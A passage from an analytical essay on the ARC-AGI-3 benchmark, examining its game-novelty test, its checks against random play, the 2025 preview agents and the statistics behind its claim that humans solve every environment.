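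Such habits are hard for designers to notice in their own work. The Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the Foundation had hired eleven game developers, whose job is to know what players expect. One Tufa member doubted whether any human could make a game free of human ideas about games. Removing all such ideas might also defeat the purpose, because the team suspects that adults would struggle with an environment that relied on core knowledge alone.

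A player can still use language in games that contain no words. Tufa's system has a language model describe the board in words and reason about the description, which reintroduces much of what the designers removed. Even marking blue cells with a B helped it. By contrast, when one member trained a small vision model without language on a single artificial setup, the model needed about 10,000 variations to learn it. This shows how much practice prior knowledge can replace, but it doesn't prove that the environments depend on culture, because a language model also learns basic physical facts from text, such as that walls block movement and that objects persist.

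### How far the Foundation's reply goes

The ARC Prize Foundation answers that ordinary people solved the games. It recruited testers from the general population, with varied ages, incomes, jobs and levels of education, and gave them the same information as the models. Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 completed it, and it is unlikely that all six were professional players, so winning probably doesn't require a specialist.

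But the objection concerns a skill that is widespread among the public. The testers came to a centre in San Francisco, where probably few adults have never played a video game. ARC Prize does not list time spent on games among the testers' characteristics, so readers cannot tell whether the seven who failed at ls20 had played less than the six who succeeded. The shared prompt also helps some people more than others, because to anyone who knows games, an instruction to win one already suggests obstacles, a finish and a penalty for running out of something.

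Language models know this too, because they have read a vast amount about video games, which weakens the complaint that people have an unfair head start. The complaint applies best to programs that learn from nothing, and Chollet said that his kind of test would put those at a disadvantage. Knowledge of games can mislead language models, as when GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, but it can also reduce the number of experiments they need. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% could therefore reflect reasoning from the basics, knowledge of gaming conventions, or both.

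Two fairly cheap studies would help distinguish between these explanations. The Foundation could ask testers how much they play and compare the answers with their move counts. It could also follow Dubey and colleagues by giving new players, human and machine, the same environments with the colours swapped, the picture rotated and the bar redrawn as something that doesn't look like a gauge.

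## What counts as a new game, and where its difficulty comes from

The ARC Prize Foundation requires every environment to differ from existing video games and from the environments already in the set. A game that relies only on basic knowledge can still closely copy another game, which leaves little to learn for anyone who has played the other one. The foundation also has rules about what may make a game difficult, because a new game can still be hard for uninteresting reasons, such as a control that nobody would think of trying.

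### Resemblance to existing games

*ARC-AGI-3* describes an effort to avoid similarities to existing games, but no formal test for them. Players still notice some similarities. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public environments. In 37 of the 144 completed runs they analysed, the player compared something on the screen to something from outside the game. Some of these comparisons were wrong. For example, one player of bp35 thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object didn't behave like one.

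AI agents drew such comparisons about as often, in 26 of 119 successful runs. One agent related lf52 to peg solitaire, in which a peg jumps over its neighbour into an empty hole. Another interpreted ft09 as Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches the lights around it. lf52 does seem to resemble peg solitaire, since players jump pieces over one another. But the game as a whole is new, because it also has platforms that slide along tracks, several at a time.

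Most individual mechanics seem hard to guess in advance. Liu and colleagues found 1,425 cases where they could date both when a mechanic first operated and when the human player first understood it. Understanding came first in only 57 (4%). The figure for AI systems was between 5.6% and 13.2%. The true human figure is probably higher than 4%, because people may not say what seems obvious to them.

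### The 50% test

The Foundation compares two environments by the lengths of the programs that solve them. If a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the environments are probably too alike. For example, if the separate solutions have 400 and 600 lines, a single program that solved both games in 500 lines or fewer would suggest that the games are too alike.

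The test relies on description length. Two things with much in common take less space to describe together than separately, because the common part is described only once. A solver describes how to win a game, so if two games' solvers are much shorter when written together, this suggests a player would have to learn much the same things in both. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence similarly uses program length to express how far a new situation is from familiar ones.

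But the 50% threshold has an odd consequence. A program that solves both games also solves each of them alone. If the 500-line program exists, then the 600-line solver was at least 100 lines longer than it needed to be, because the joint program could have replaced it. With the shortest possible solvers, the example could never arise. Let A and B be the lengths of the shortest solvers for two games, and J the length of the shortest program that solves both. Then

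J ≥ max(A, B) ≥ (A + B) / 2

The pair fails the test only if J is no more than (A + B) / 2, which means that A, B and J must all be equal. One program must then be a shortest solution to both games.

Solving a game and an exact copy of it together takes only 50% less code than solving them separately, which is just enough for the copy to fail the test. Two games with 500-line solvers that share 400 lines need 600 lines together, a saving of 40%, so they count as different. The test is weaker still when the games differ in size. If a 600-line solver for one game also solves a smaller game whose own solver has 200 lines, the saving is 25%. A developer could therefore pass off the first few levels of an existing environment as a new one.

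The test can still catch some pairs because real solvers are longer than they need to be. A developer writing one solver for both games may find a general rule that replaces several special cases in the separate solvers. Programs that AI agents write to imitate these games often contain special cases, and the software in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* repeatedly prompts its agent to replace them with shared rules. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes this prompting as a practical stand-in for minimising description length and reports that it raised scores in three of four settings.

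No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so the result of the test depends on how hard someone tried to shorten the solvers. Two games will look more alike than they are if their separate solvers are longer than necessary, or more different if the joint solver is.

The test also depends on what counts as a solver. The games are deterministic, so a fixed list of moves is enough to win, and the Foundation has released software that wins every public game by replaying human moves. If such a list counts as a solver, two games with identical rules but different maps would look unrelated. A few lines of code that tried every sequence of moves would eventually win any of the games, so counting that as a solver would make them all look the same. The test makes sense only for programs that work out their moves from the rules and don't need too many of them. *ARC-AGI-3* does not specify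 this restriction or report how many candidates failed the test. Comparing every pair among 135 environments would take 9,045 comparisons, so the developers may have used the test mainly on pairs that already looked suspiciously similar.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the games differ. The researchers trained a small neural network on recordings of people playing about two thirds of the public environments, and had it predict the next frame in the others. They then checked its predictions for 69 mechanics from the first two levels of 20 games. To pass, its predictions for a mechanic had to average 70% accuracy on the cells that the mechanic changes.

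| Network | Share of mechanics that reached the standard |
|---|---|
| Trained on other games, no learning in the new game | 4% |
| No earlier training, learns in the new game | 24% |
| Trained on other games, learns in the new game | 69% |

Practice on other games therefore gave the network almost no information about a new game's rules, but it did help the network learn them. This is roughly what the novelty rule is meant to achieve. But the network predicts coloured cells, so a familiar rule that looks different also counts as new. Of the 69 mechanics, 21 are only bars or counters that track moves or some other budget. A person who understood one of these would probably recognise the next.

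### The rules on difficulty

A mechanic consists of a condition and an effect. In bp35, for example, clicking a green support removes it, and the player's character moves up if gravity points up and the cell above is free. Each environment must have several mechanics and at least six levels, and a person should be able to finish it in about 20 minutes. The public environments have six to ten levels each, 183 in total. Successful attempts in the Foundation's human tests took a median of 8.1 minutes.

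The first level is a wordless tutorial that introduces the basic way of interacting with the game. The designers intend it to be easy for both people and AI, accept that even random moves will sometimes complete it, and give it the least weight in the score. Later levels are meant to be hard because players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The Foundation calls this "difficulty through composition" and contrasts it with obscurity and with complexity for its own sake.

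The public games keep adding things to learn. Liu and colleagues counted 320 mechanics needed to finish them, or about 13 per game. They did not count an old mechanic again when it was reused in a harder layout.

The easier a tutorial is, though, the weaker a win is as evidence of what the player has learned. ARC Prize describes how Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. Opus kept that theory in the second level, which requires the player to match shapes and push things, and never recovered.

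### How ar25 builds up

In ar25, the player has to cover targets with shapes and their mirror images. The arrow keys move the selected object.

In the first level, the player learns how reflections move. If the mirror line is vertical, moving a shape one cell to the left moves its reflection one cell to the right. Opus 4.7 inferred this by its fourth move and completed the level.

In the second level, the player can also move the mirror line. If there are targets in columns 10 and 30, a shape and its reflection can cover both only when the mirror is halfway between them, in column 20. The player therefore has to use the old rule to work out where the mirror should go. Moving the mirror one cell also shifts the reflection by two, which is easy to get wrong. Opus didn't discover that the mirror could move until its 227th move. It then invented rules about punching holes and flipping shapes,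 and got no further.

In the third level, a target can cover the marker that shows which piece is selected. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of a game as a program. One version of the agent did not check its theory against earlier moves. When it revised the program to deal with the hidden marker, its predictions for the new level improved, but the program now got only one of 16 recorded moves from the first level right, down from all 16. The rules from the first level still applied, so the new theory had to be wrong. The hidden marker seems closer to obscurity than to composition, since the player has to keep track of something that was visible before.

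The designers could have made ar25 harder by keeping the mirror fixed and enlarging the board. A player who had understood the first level would then have needed more moves but had nothing new to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* calls a game built this way an "anti-pattern".

The maze game tu93 shows the problem with enlarging a single mechanic, because a short route-finding program can solve a maze of any size. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played tu93 with software that let it write and run code. The model first wrote a maze solver, then added a program with rules for combat, and later another for patrols that move around the maze. The first program would have been enough if the levels had only been bigger mazes.

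Players can sometimes still rely on computing power when a game combines mechanics. In the fifth level of cn04, the player has to join pieces at their connectors without overlapping them, and one piece grows, which changes its outline and connectors. Zeng and colleagues' agent wrote these rules into its program and used the program to search for an arrangement that paired all 14 connectors. It finished the level in 279 moves, while a version that kept its theory in prose needed 1,219.

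### Composition, length or obscurity

A late level can be hard because it combines earlier lessons, because it is long, or because something in it is unclear. During development, the Foundation looked at where human testers dropped out. It treated a sharp rise in dropouts at one level as a likely sign of an unclear mechanic or an unintended jump in difficulty. It sent games back to their developers if too few people could finish them.

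Exactly ten people tried each of five public games, so ARC Prize's results for those games show where every player stopped. The table gives the number of players who completed each level.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ar25 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| ft09 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| ka59 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
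| vc33 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | – |

The designers were aiming for the pattern seen in ar25. Nine of the ten players completed the first five levels, and four of those nine then stopped in the last three, where they had the most to combine. But in ft09, everyone who completed the fourth level finished the game. In ka59, three people failed the tutorial level and two more failed the level that Opus failed. These early failures suggest that the difficulty came from obscurity, since players who found the central idea mostly did well and the others made almost no progress. Across the five games, 22 attempts failed, ten in the first two levels and only six in the last two.

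Some of the other games have sharper drops. Of the ten players who got furthest in su15, three failed the fifth level, and the three who passed it completed all nine. The Foundation treated this kind of drop as a warning sign, but su15 is in the published set. In lf52, eight players completed nine levels, but only four of them completed the tenth. This could be because the last level combines everything from the earlier levels, or because it is a very hard puzzle.

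A game's length explains little about how many players finish it. Zeng and colleagues list human baselines of 1,843 moves for wa30 and 208 for ft09, yet similar shares of players finished the two games. Across all 25 public games, the correlation between the number of moves and the share of players who finished is about −0.25, which is too weak to mean much with so few games. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so most players who failed did not run out of time. Some may have been able to continue but chose not to. Testers earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had reason to leave a confusing game and try another.

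Composition is harder to separate from obscurity, because levels that combine old mechanics often introduce new ones too. Ideally, a tester would teach new players each mechanic separately and then give them only a late level. The think-aloud recordings are a rough substitute, because they show when a player had understood the rules. When Liu and colleagues could establish that a player had recognised every required mechanic, the player still needed another 95 moves on average to finish the level. Unclear rules can't explain those moves, although some of them were steps in a long solution. Only 228 of 1,057 completed levels had enough evidence to be included, and the sample leaves out everyone who gave up.

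Onoda and colleagues gave a simple exploring program the exact next frame for any move, which removed all uncertainty about the mechanics. The program still completed the second level within 1,000 moves in only 30% of its runs, and in four of the 20 games it never completed a level. It looked at most two moves ahead and had no information about the goal, so a better planner would have done more with the same frames.

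Frontier models seem to have more trouble finding the rules than combining them. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it usually needs about as many moves as a person. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI agents with specialised software needed 49 further moves after recognising all the rules, about half as many as people. This may be because many of the agents could try out a plan in software first.

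## Building the games and testing them against random play

A game that follows all the rules on knowledge, novelty and difficulty is still useless as a test if a program can win it by trying moves until something works. In the summer of 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation let outside developers run their software on six early games and learned how easily this happens. It later had software play each new game at random for up to a million moves to find levels a player could win by luck.

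### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize offered $7,500 in prizes for its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, which it described in the announcement as an informal way to probe the new games. Developers practised on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The organisers then ran eight of the 12 submissions on three hidden games, sp80, lp85 and as66. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, who wrote the winning entry, told Machine Learning Street Talk that the purpose was to find out whether an obvious trick would defeat the benchmark.

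ARC Prize published the results of seven entries on the hidden games.

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the level and learns from wins | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the level without learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
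| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves, filtered by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model that watches video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model; crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

ARC Prize labelled the top four entries "smart random" because they all searched through large numbers of moves with some kind of filter. Entries that used language models completed far fewer levels. The organisers ranked entries by levels completed, but ranking them by score, which compares an entry's move count with a person's, gives a different order. Fluxonian completed five levels to Blind Squirrel's 13, but it used about a tenth as many moves and scored higher.

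### Looking for actions that do something

A program that learns from rewards gets little feedback in these games, because the only reward is for finishing a level. Smit had two weeks, and first tried to build a program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict. When that didn't work in time, Smit settled for the cruder assumption that an action is worth taking if it changes the picture.

Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the guide to StochasticGoose's code, describes the method. A small neural network takes the current frame and estimates, for each of five keys and each of the 4,096 cells, the chance that using it would change the frame. The program picks an action at random but favours those with high estimates. It then checks whether the frame changed and uses the result as a new training example for the network. The program stores up to 200,000 different examples. When it reaches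 a new level, it deletes them and resets the network.

The network applies the same small detectors everywhere on the screen, so once it has learned that one coloured block responds to a click, its estimates also rise for blocks that look the same. After nearly 350 wasted clicks in vc33, StochasticGoose clicked mostly on the shapes that respond. That left so few options that it could find winning combinations by chance, without learning what the switches did or what the goal of the level was.

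An oversight in the preview games helped Smit's program. The bar showing how many moves were left didn't change when an action had no effect, so an unchanged frame reliably meant that the action had done nothing. If the bar had moved after every action, every frame would have differed from the one before, and the program would have had to find the bar and ignore it.

### Mapping a level

The preview games are deterministic, so a program can also map a level while playing it. Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, recorded each distinct frame as a point and each action as an arrow to the frame that followed. It dropped actions that led in circles or changed nothing. After finishing a level, it worked backwards from the win to label the recorded frames with their distance from it, then trained a small network to favour moves that bring a win closer. Unlike StochasticGoose, it therefore learned something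 about how to win.

Explore It Till You Solve It, the entry by Rudakov and colleagues, did no learning. It blanked out anything that looked like a status bar, so frames that differed only in the number of moves left counted as the same. It divided the rest of the picture into single-colour patches and sorted them by how much their size, shape and colour resembled a button's. It then headed for the nearest point on its map with an untested promising action.

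This program finished third with only 12 levels because of a bug. It didn't cross off actions that restarted the level, so it could get stuck repeating one. Rudakov and colleagues fixed the bug and ran the program five more times, for eight hours each. It completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. The table shows how many actions it typically needed for each of the first five levels in three of the games.

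| Level | vc33 | as66 | ls20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 39 | 124 |
| 2 | 7 | 44 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 36 | 123 | never finished |
| 4 | 321 | 99 | never finished |
| 5 | 287 | 2,200 | never finished |

In as66, the program completed all nine levels in every run, so the hidden game offered almost no protection against a persistent search. ls20 held up much better from its third level on, where the symbol's colour matters as well as its shape. A person who has understood the first two levels only has to apply the same idea again, but each extra colour gives the program another copy of almost the whole map to search. This is a good reason to build difficulty out of several mechanics, because an addition that is easy for people to learn can greatly increase the searching a program has to do.

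Even unfiltered random play did surprisingly well. Rudakov and colleagues' random program completed six levels of the hidden games in 4,000 actions per game, while Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had completed five in about as many actions. ARC Prize admitted that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search" and promised to make later ones more resistant to it.

### The studio

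Development began in early 2025 with a lead designer and one engineer. They worked in Unity, a commercial video game engine. The Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, told Push to Talk that Unity made the process very slow and that such simple games didn't need it. The Foundation replaced Unity with its own engine, written in Python.

In this engine, a game is a short program. Its file defines first the sprites, which are named rectangles of coloured cells, and then the levels, according to ARC Prize's *Create ARC-AGI-3 Environment*. The rules go in a function that handles the player's actions, as the example in ARC Prize's *ARCEngine* shows. The engine had to produce at least 1,000 frames a second, and the version the Foundation publicly released in January 2026 runs at over 2,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

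Automatic testing requires that speed, although players don't need it. If each move produces one frame, a million random moves take about 17 minutes at 1,000 frames a second, compared with more than four and a half hours at the 60 frames a second of an ordinary video game.

Programming the games was often easier than thinking of them. ARC Prize's early project page, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, asked the public for ideas, and the company Surge AI helped with some of the first concepts. Kamradt also had to do more managing than expected. Halfway through, the Foundation changed how it paid the developers, and it also let some of them go. The turnover may be why the technical report thanks 17 developers by name, while Kamradt spoke of needing 11.

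As *ARC-AGI-3* describes, each game went through four stages:

- **Specification.** The developer described the idea, in a text file of about half a page, and the team criticised it before anyone wrote code.
- **Internal.** The developer built a prototype and tried it out on colleagues.
- **External.** People who had never seen the game played it, and the developer reworked it if too few could finish.
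- **Done.** The game was ready for the Foundation to assign to the public or one of the hidden sets.

The Foundation first expected each developer to finish one game before starting the next. But developers got more done with three or four under way at once, because they could program some while others waited for comments or testers. Outside testers tried 414 candidate games, about three for every game in the final set.

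### The automatic checks

Software tested the games throughout this process. The simplest tests checked that a game loaded and ran. A program then played at random for up to 50,000 steps to catch games that were too easy to win by chance. A longer run of 1,000,000 steps checked that random play never completed any level after the first. Another run of the same length covered all the levels, mainly to find programming faults such as crashes, invalid frames and rare sequences of moves that left the game in an inconsistent state.

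The software also replayed recordings of games that the developer had won or lost and checked that the same moves still led to the same result. This catches changes to one level that accidentally break another, a common problem in game development. A replayed win also proves that a solution exists, though that solution comes from the game's developer.

If each attempt at a level lasts 100 moves, a million-step run has time for 10,000 attempts. If random play wins the level once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the run will contain no wins. To measure chances this small, the Foundation needed a method that doesn't depend on waiting for a random win.

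### Calculating the chance of a random win

The Foundation's software builds a graph of each level, much like the maps the preview agents drew. It starts from the level's opening position, tries the available actions and records where each one leads. When two routes end in the same position, it records that position as a single point in the graph. It stops when it has explored everything or reached a limit on time or size.

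A small invented level shows how such a graph gives the chance of winning. A piece stands in a corridor with a pit on its left and an empty cell on its right. The exit is just past the empty cell. The player has two keys, left and right, and a random player presses each half the time.

```
 PIT  <-- left --  START  -- right -->  MIDDLE  -- right -->  EXIT
(loss)               ^                    |                   (win)
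                     +------- left -------+
```

Pressing right and then left brings the piece back to the start. A simulation would record this as a new stretch of play, but on the graph it is the same point as before, so four points describe every possible game, however long. Let s be the chance of eventually winning from the start, and m the chance from the middle. Each is the average of the chances at the two points where the next move may lead:

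s = ½ × 0 + ½ × m

m = ½ × s + ½ × 1

Putting the second equation into the first gives s = ¼s + ¼, so s = 1/3. A random player wins this level one time in three.

Many real levels have too many positions to map completely, but a partial graph still limits what the random player's chance of winning can be. After two moves in the corridor, the player has a 1/4 chance of having won, a 1/2 chance of having lost, and a 1/4 chance of being back at the start. The chance of eventually winning is therefore between 1/4, if all the unfinished games end in losses, and 1/2, if they all end in wins. After four moves, the range narrows to between 5/16 and 6/16. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation's software can also produce such bounds, but doesn't give the procedure.

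In the same example, moving the exit further away does little to prevent lucky wins. If the exit is 20 steps from the start and the pit is still next to the start, a random player with unlimited moves wins one time in 21. A level is much safer if any mistake ends the attempt. When only one of four keys is right at each step, the random player has a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting six steps right and a 1 in 16,384 chance of getting seven right.

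Keys that do nothing also lower the random player's chance of winning if moves are limited. With two working keys and four moves, the random player wins the corridor level 31% of the time. Adding two keys that do nothing but use up a move cuts this to 18%, although the level is no harder to understand.

### The threshold and the opening levels

The Foundation's limit is that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The only exact figure it has published is 1 in 355, for the first level of ls20, which is about 28 times the limit. The graph of this level contains the same pattern three times because the player has three lives. If the figure covers all three lives, the chance of winning on any one life is about 1 in 1,060.

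The level is acceptable because the designers exempt opening levels, which serve as tutorials. A short route to the exit and few ways to go wrong make a tutorial easy for people, but they also help a random player. A stricter limit would have forced the designers to make the tutorial harder for people too.

The exemption must also apply to the short random run, although *ARC-AGI-3* describes that run as a check that no level can be beaten by accident. If a random game of ls20 lasted 100 moves, 50,000 steps would allow 500 games. With a 1 in 355 chance of winning each game, the chance of at least one win would be about 75%.

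An agent that can retry freely may also get past the limit of 1 in 10,000. In the preview, an agent could make up to 96,000 moves in a single game. At 100 moves per attempt, that allows 960 attempts, which give about a 9% chance of winning a level that only just meets the limit. But the chance of winning several such levels in a row is tiny, and a win that takes thousands of moves adds almost nothing to the official score.

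### What random play can't detect

The limit applies to a player that chooses every action with equal probability. None of the successful preview agents played that way, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the two winners as "informed search".

The difference is largest in games where the player clicks. Suppose a player wins a level by clicking a certain button three times within 20 moves. The button covers 16 of the screen's 4,096 cells. A player who clicks random cells hits the button once in 256 clicks on average and wins the level about once in 15,500 attempts, so the level meets the Foundation's limit. Now suppose the screen shows ten shapes, including the button, and a program clicks random shapes instead of random cells. It wins 32% of the time without learning what the button does.

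The Foundation could have tested for this with its existing software. Its graph shows how many different positions a level has, which largely determines how long a systematic search will take. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, but Rudakov and colleagues' program needed only 124 moves to win it. A second threshold, for the number of moves such a program needs, would have measured resistance to the methods that won the preview, but *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't report one.

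The Foundation made the released games harder to search. Smit said that the bar now moves even when an action changes nothing else, which removes the signal that StochasticGoose relied on. Smit thinks a search can still get through the first level, but that the second would take an enormous amount of computing power. Tufa Labs switched to a language model that writes and runs code, and ARC Prize calls the result a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose.

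Parts of the old approach remain useful. An entry by a competitor called Reki, which came second to Tufa Labs for the first milestone prize of 2026, combines a language model with fixed rules for clicking, according to ARC Prize. The system clicks small shapes in rare colours first and stops clicking a type of object if doing so never changes anything. Rudakov and colleagues' program and StochasticGoose used much the same ideas in the preview. In Reki's system, these ideas save moves while the language model works out the game, so a good result can come partly from search and partly from understanding.

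Random testing can also miss faults in the software. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that one version of the toolkit for playing the games locally registered a win in 18 of the 25 public games after a click with no coordinates. A random player that sends only properly formed actions would never trigger this fault. The paper also reports that repeating simple actions wins the other seven games, and concludes that the public set can't distinguish intelligent exploration from trivial tricks. That conclusion seems too strong, because every game has at least six levels, so such easy wins suggest that the toolkit recorded them wrongly. The paper's tests don't show that the Foundation's own servers had the same fault.

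On 14 April 2026, less than three weeks after launch, the Foundation issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. The changelog gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the new versions fixed faults that the checks had missed.

A bad puzzle can also pass the automatic checks. For example, a four-digit lock with no clues has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening on a random guess, which would just meet the Foundation's limit. Its developer, who knows the code, could record a winning game for the software to replay. The lock would fail only when the Foundation gave it to people who had never seen it.

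## What it means that humans can solve every environment

The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two people finished each game. The Foundation paid members of the public to try its candidate games and accepted only those that met this standard. Software can prove that a game has a solution, but showing that a newcomer can find it requires testing the game on people who have never seen it. The Foundation's data do not support the broader claims that most people can solve most of the games or that an average person would score 100%.

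### The study

During the 2025 preview, the Foundation collected the moves of people who played on its website. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the Foundation couldn't use these moves as the human standard because it wanted to measure only first encounters, and someone who logged in might already have played the same game anonymously. The Foundation planned a controlled study of more than 200 people and eventually tested more than twice as many.

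According to Chollet and colleagues, the Foundation tested people for ARC-AGI-2 in groups of up to 34 in a conference room. Those sessions were months apart, which is too long for a developer to wait to find out whether a change to a game has worked. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation held smaller 90-minute sessions in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

Testers had one attempt at each game and earned $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Together they made 2,893 attempts at the 414 candidate games and played for 427.9 hours.

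*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 testers, but the Foundation gave the number as 458 when it released the data in April 2026. Neither document explains the difference. The lower figure may exclude people whose sessions the Foundation discarded for lack of effort, or include only people who played games that made the final set.

### Two finishers out of ten

About ten people tried each game in the final set, and at least two had to complete every level independently. If fewer did, the game went back to its developer. The team also looked for levels where many players dropped out and watched replays move by move. Dropout counts alone can't show whether people stopped because they never tried the right control or because they understood the level but got lost in a long solution.

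The Foundation hasn't published how many of the rejected candidates failed human testing and how many were dropped for other reasons. The candidates averaged seven attempts each, so the Foundation probably dropped some before ten people had tried them.

The rule that at least two of ten testers must finish a game is lenient. Suppose only one person in ten can finish a particular game. The chance that none of the ten testers finishes it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. That leaves a 26% chance that the game passes.

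| Share of people who can finish the game | Chance that it passes with ten testers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

More testers make the rule easier to meet. Fourteen people played the public game bp35, and two finished it. With 14 players, a game that one person in ten can finish would pass 42% of the time. This result also leaves the true share of people who can finish bp35 very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 43%.

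A game could also get several chances to pass. If a developer's changes made no difference and ten new people tried each version, a game that one person in ten can finish would have a 60% chance of passing at least once in three rounds. Most changes presumably made the games clearer, since that was their purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't give the number of rounds.

If a game's published solve rate comes from the same plays that got it accepted, the rate will tend to be too high for the hardest games. A game that one person in ten can finish is accepted only if at least two of its ten testers happen to finish it. Accepted games of this difficulty will have an average recorded solve rate of 23%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

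The rule still meets the Foundation's main need. It almost never rejects a game that half the public can finish, and it would reject a bad puzzle such as the four-digit lock with no clues. Even if each tester had time to try 100 codes, the chance that at least two of the ten would open the lock is about 0.4%.

### How many players finished the public games

The Foundation released the full records for the 25 public games. Of the 342 plays, 145 ended with every level complete, which is 42%.

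| Share of players who finished | Games |
|---|---|
| All | r11l (10 of 10) |
| More than half | cd82, m0r0, sc25, tu93, vc33 |
| Exactly half | ar25, cn04, sk48, tr87 |
| Between a quarter and a half | dc22, ft09, ka59, lf52, lp85, ls20, re86, s5i5, sb26, tn36, wa30 |
| Less than a quarter | bp35 (2 of 14), g50t (3 of 14), sp80 (2 of 12), su15 (3 of 13) |

The game lp85 slightly lowers the overall share of successful plays. It had been part of the preview, so it had 54 plays, of which only 15 were successful. Without lp85, the share is 45%. If we picked one tester at random for each of the 25 games, we would expect about 11 of them to finish.

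The typical tester didn't finish the typical game, yet *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that people can "reliably" solve the environments. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 42%. The website can also mislead. *Task sp80*, ARC Prize's public page for the game sp80, lists "Humans" at 100%, although ten of the 12 testers failed to finish the game.

No single person has been shown to be able to solve every game. A tester saw about nine games in a session, so the 100% figure combines the successes of hundreds of people, each on a few games.

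Outsiders have to rely on the Foundation's statement that at least two people finished each of the 110 hidden games. Solve rates on the public games are a poor guide to the hidden ones, because the Foundation's documents give conflicting accounts of which are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly harder for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

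The earlier puzzles showed a similar gap between what someone can solve and what most people do solve. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of online workers, 790 of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks were each solved by at least one person within three attempts, but average accuracy on the harder half of the tasks was 64.2%. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes the same point about ARC-AGI-2, where "100%" also meant that at least two people had solved each task, or at least part of it. The post reports no known case of anyone scoring 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks.

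### What an average tester would score

Soon after the release, a commenter in a Hacker News thread titled *ARC-AGI-3* described a hypothetical AI that picks one of the human testers at random for each game and copies that person's moves. Its score would have to be below 100%, but the commenter couldn't tell whether it would be 90% or 50%, and so found it hard to judge what the scores of real AI systems meant.

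The public game re86 shows why the average human score is well below 100%. Five of its 11 players completed all eight levels. According to ARC Prize, four of them scored 100%, and the fifth scored 89% because of extra moves. The other six could get credit only for the levels they completed, and later levels count for more. Three of them completed six levels, which is worth at most 58%. The other three completed no more than two, which is worth at most 8%. The average score for the game is therefore at most about 63%.

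The same calculation is possible for all 25 games, because the Foundation lists how far the best ten players got in each. Even if every player had matched the human baseline's efficiency on every level they completed, the average score across the games would be at most about 64%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* estimated from the official gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI didn't explain its calculation, and it had an interest in a low figure because the post defended its own model's performance. But 48% is consistent with the ceiling of 64%. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2, a critic of the benchmark, had earlier estimated 40% to 80% from the Foundation's graphs with Claude's help.

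The choice of human score hardly affects the comparison at release, when the best models scored below 1%, but it matters much more for later models. In the same post, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The model seems to have less than half of human ability if the human score is 100%, but it was already fairly close to the average tester's score of 48%.

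The official score compares an AI's moves on each level with those of the people who completed that level, rather than using this average. Testers who got stuck therefore don't affect the standard, and an AI can do better than the average tester and still score far below 100%.

### Sessions and plays that the figures leave out

The average tester in these calculations also differs slightly from the average person who came to the testing centre. The Foundation excluded the sessions of testers who rushed through the games, gave up on the difficult ones and looked for easier ones, because they seemed to have misunderstood the payment scheme.

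They may have understood it well. A tester who spends 20 minutes on a game with a one in five chance of success can expect to earn $1. Two easier games, each with even odds, would take about the same time and earn $5 on average. Most people didn't play this way, probably because the bonuses were small compared with the fee for attending.

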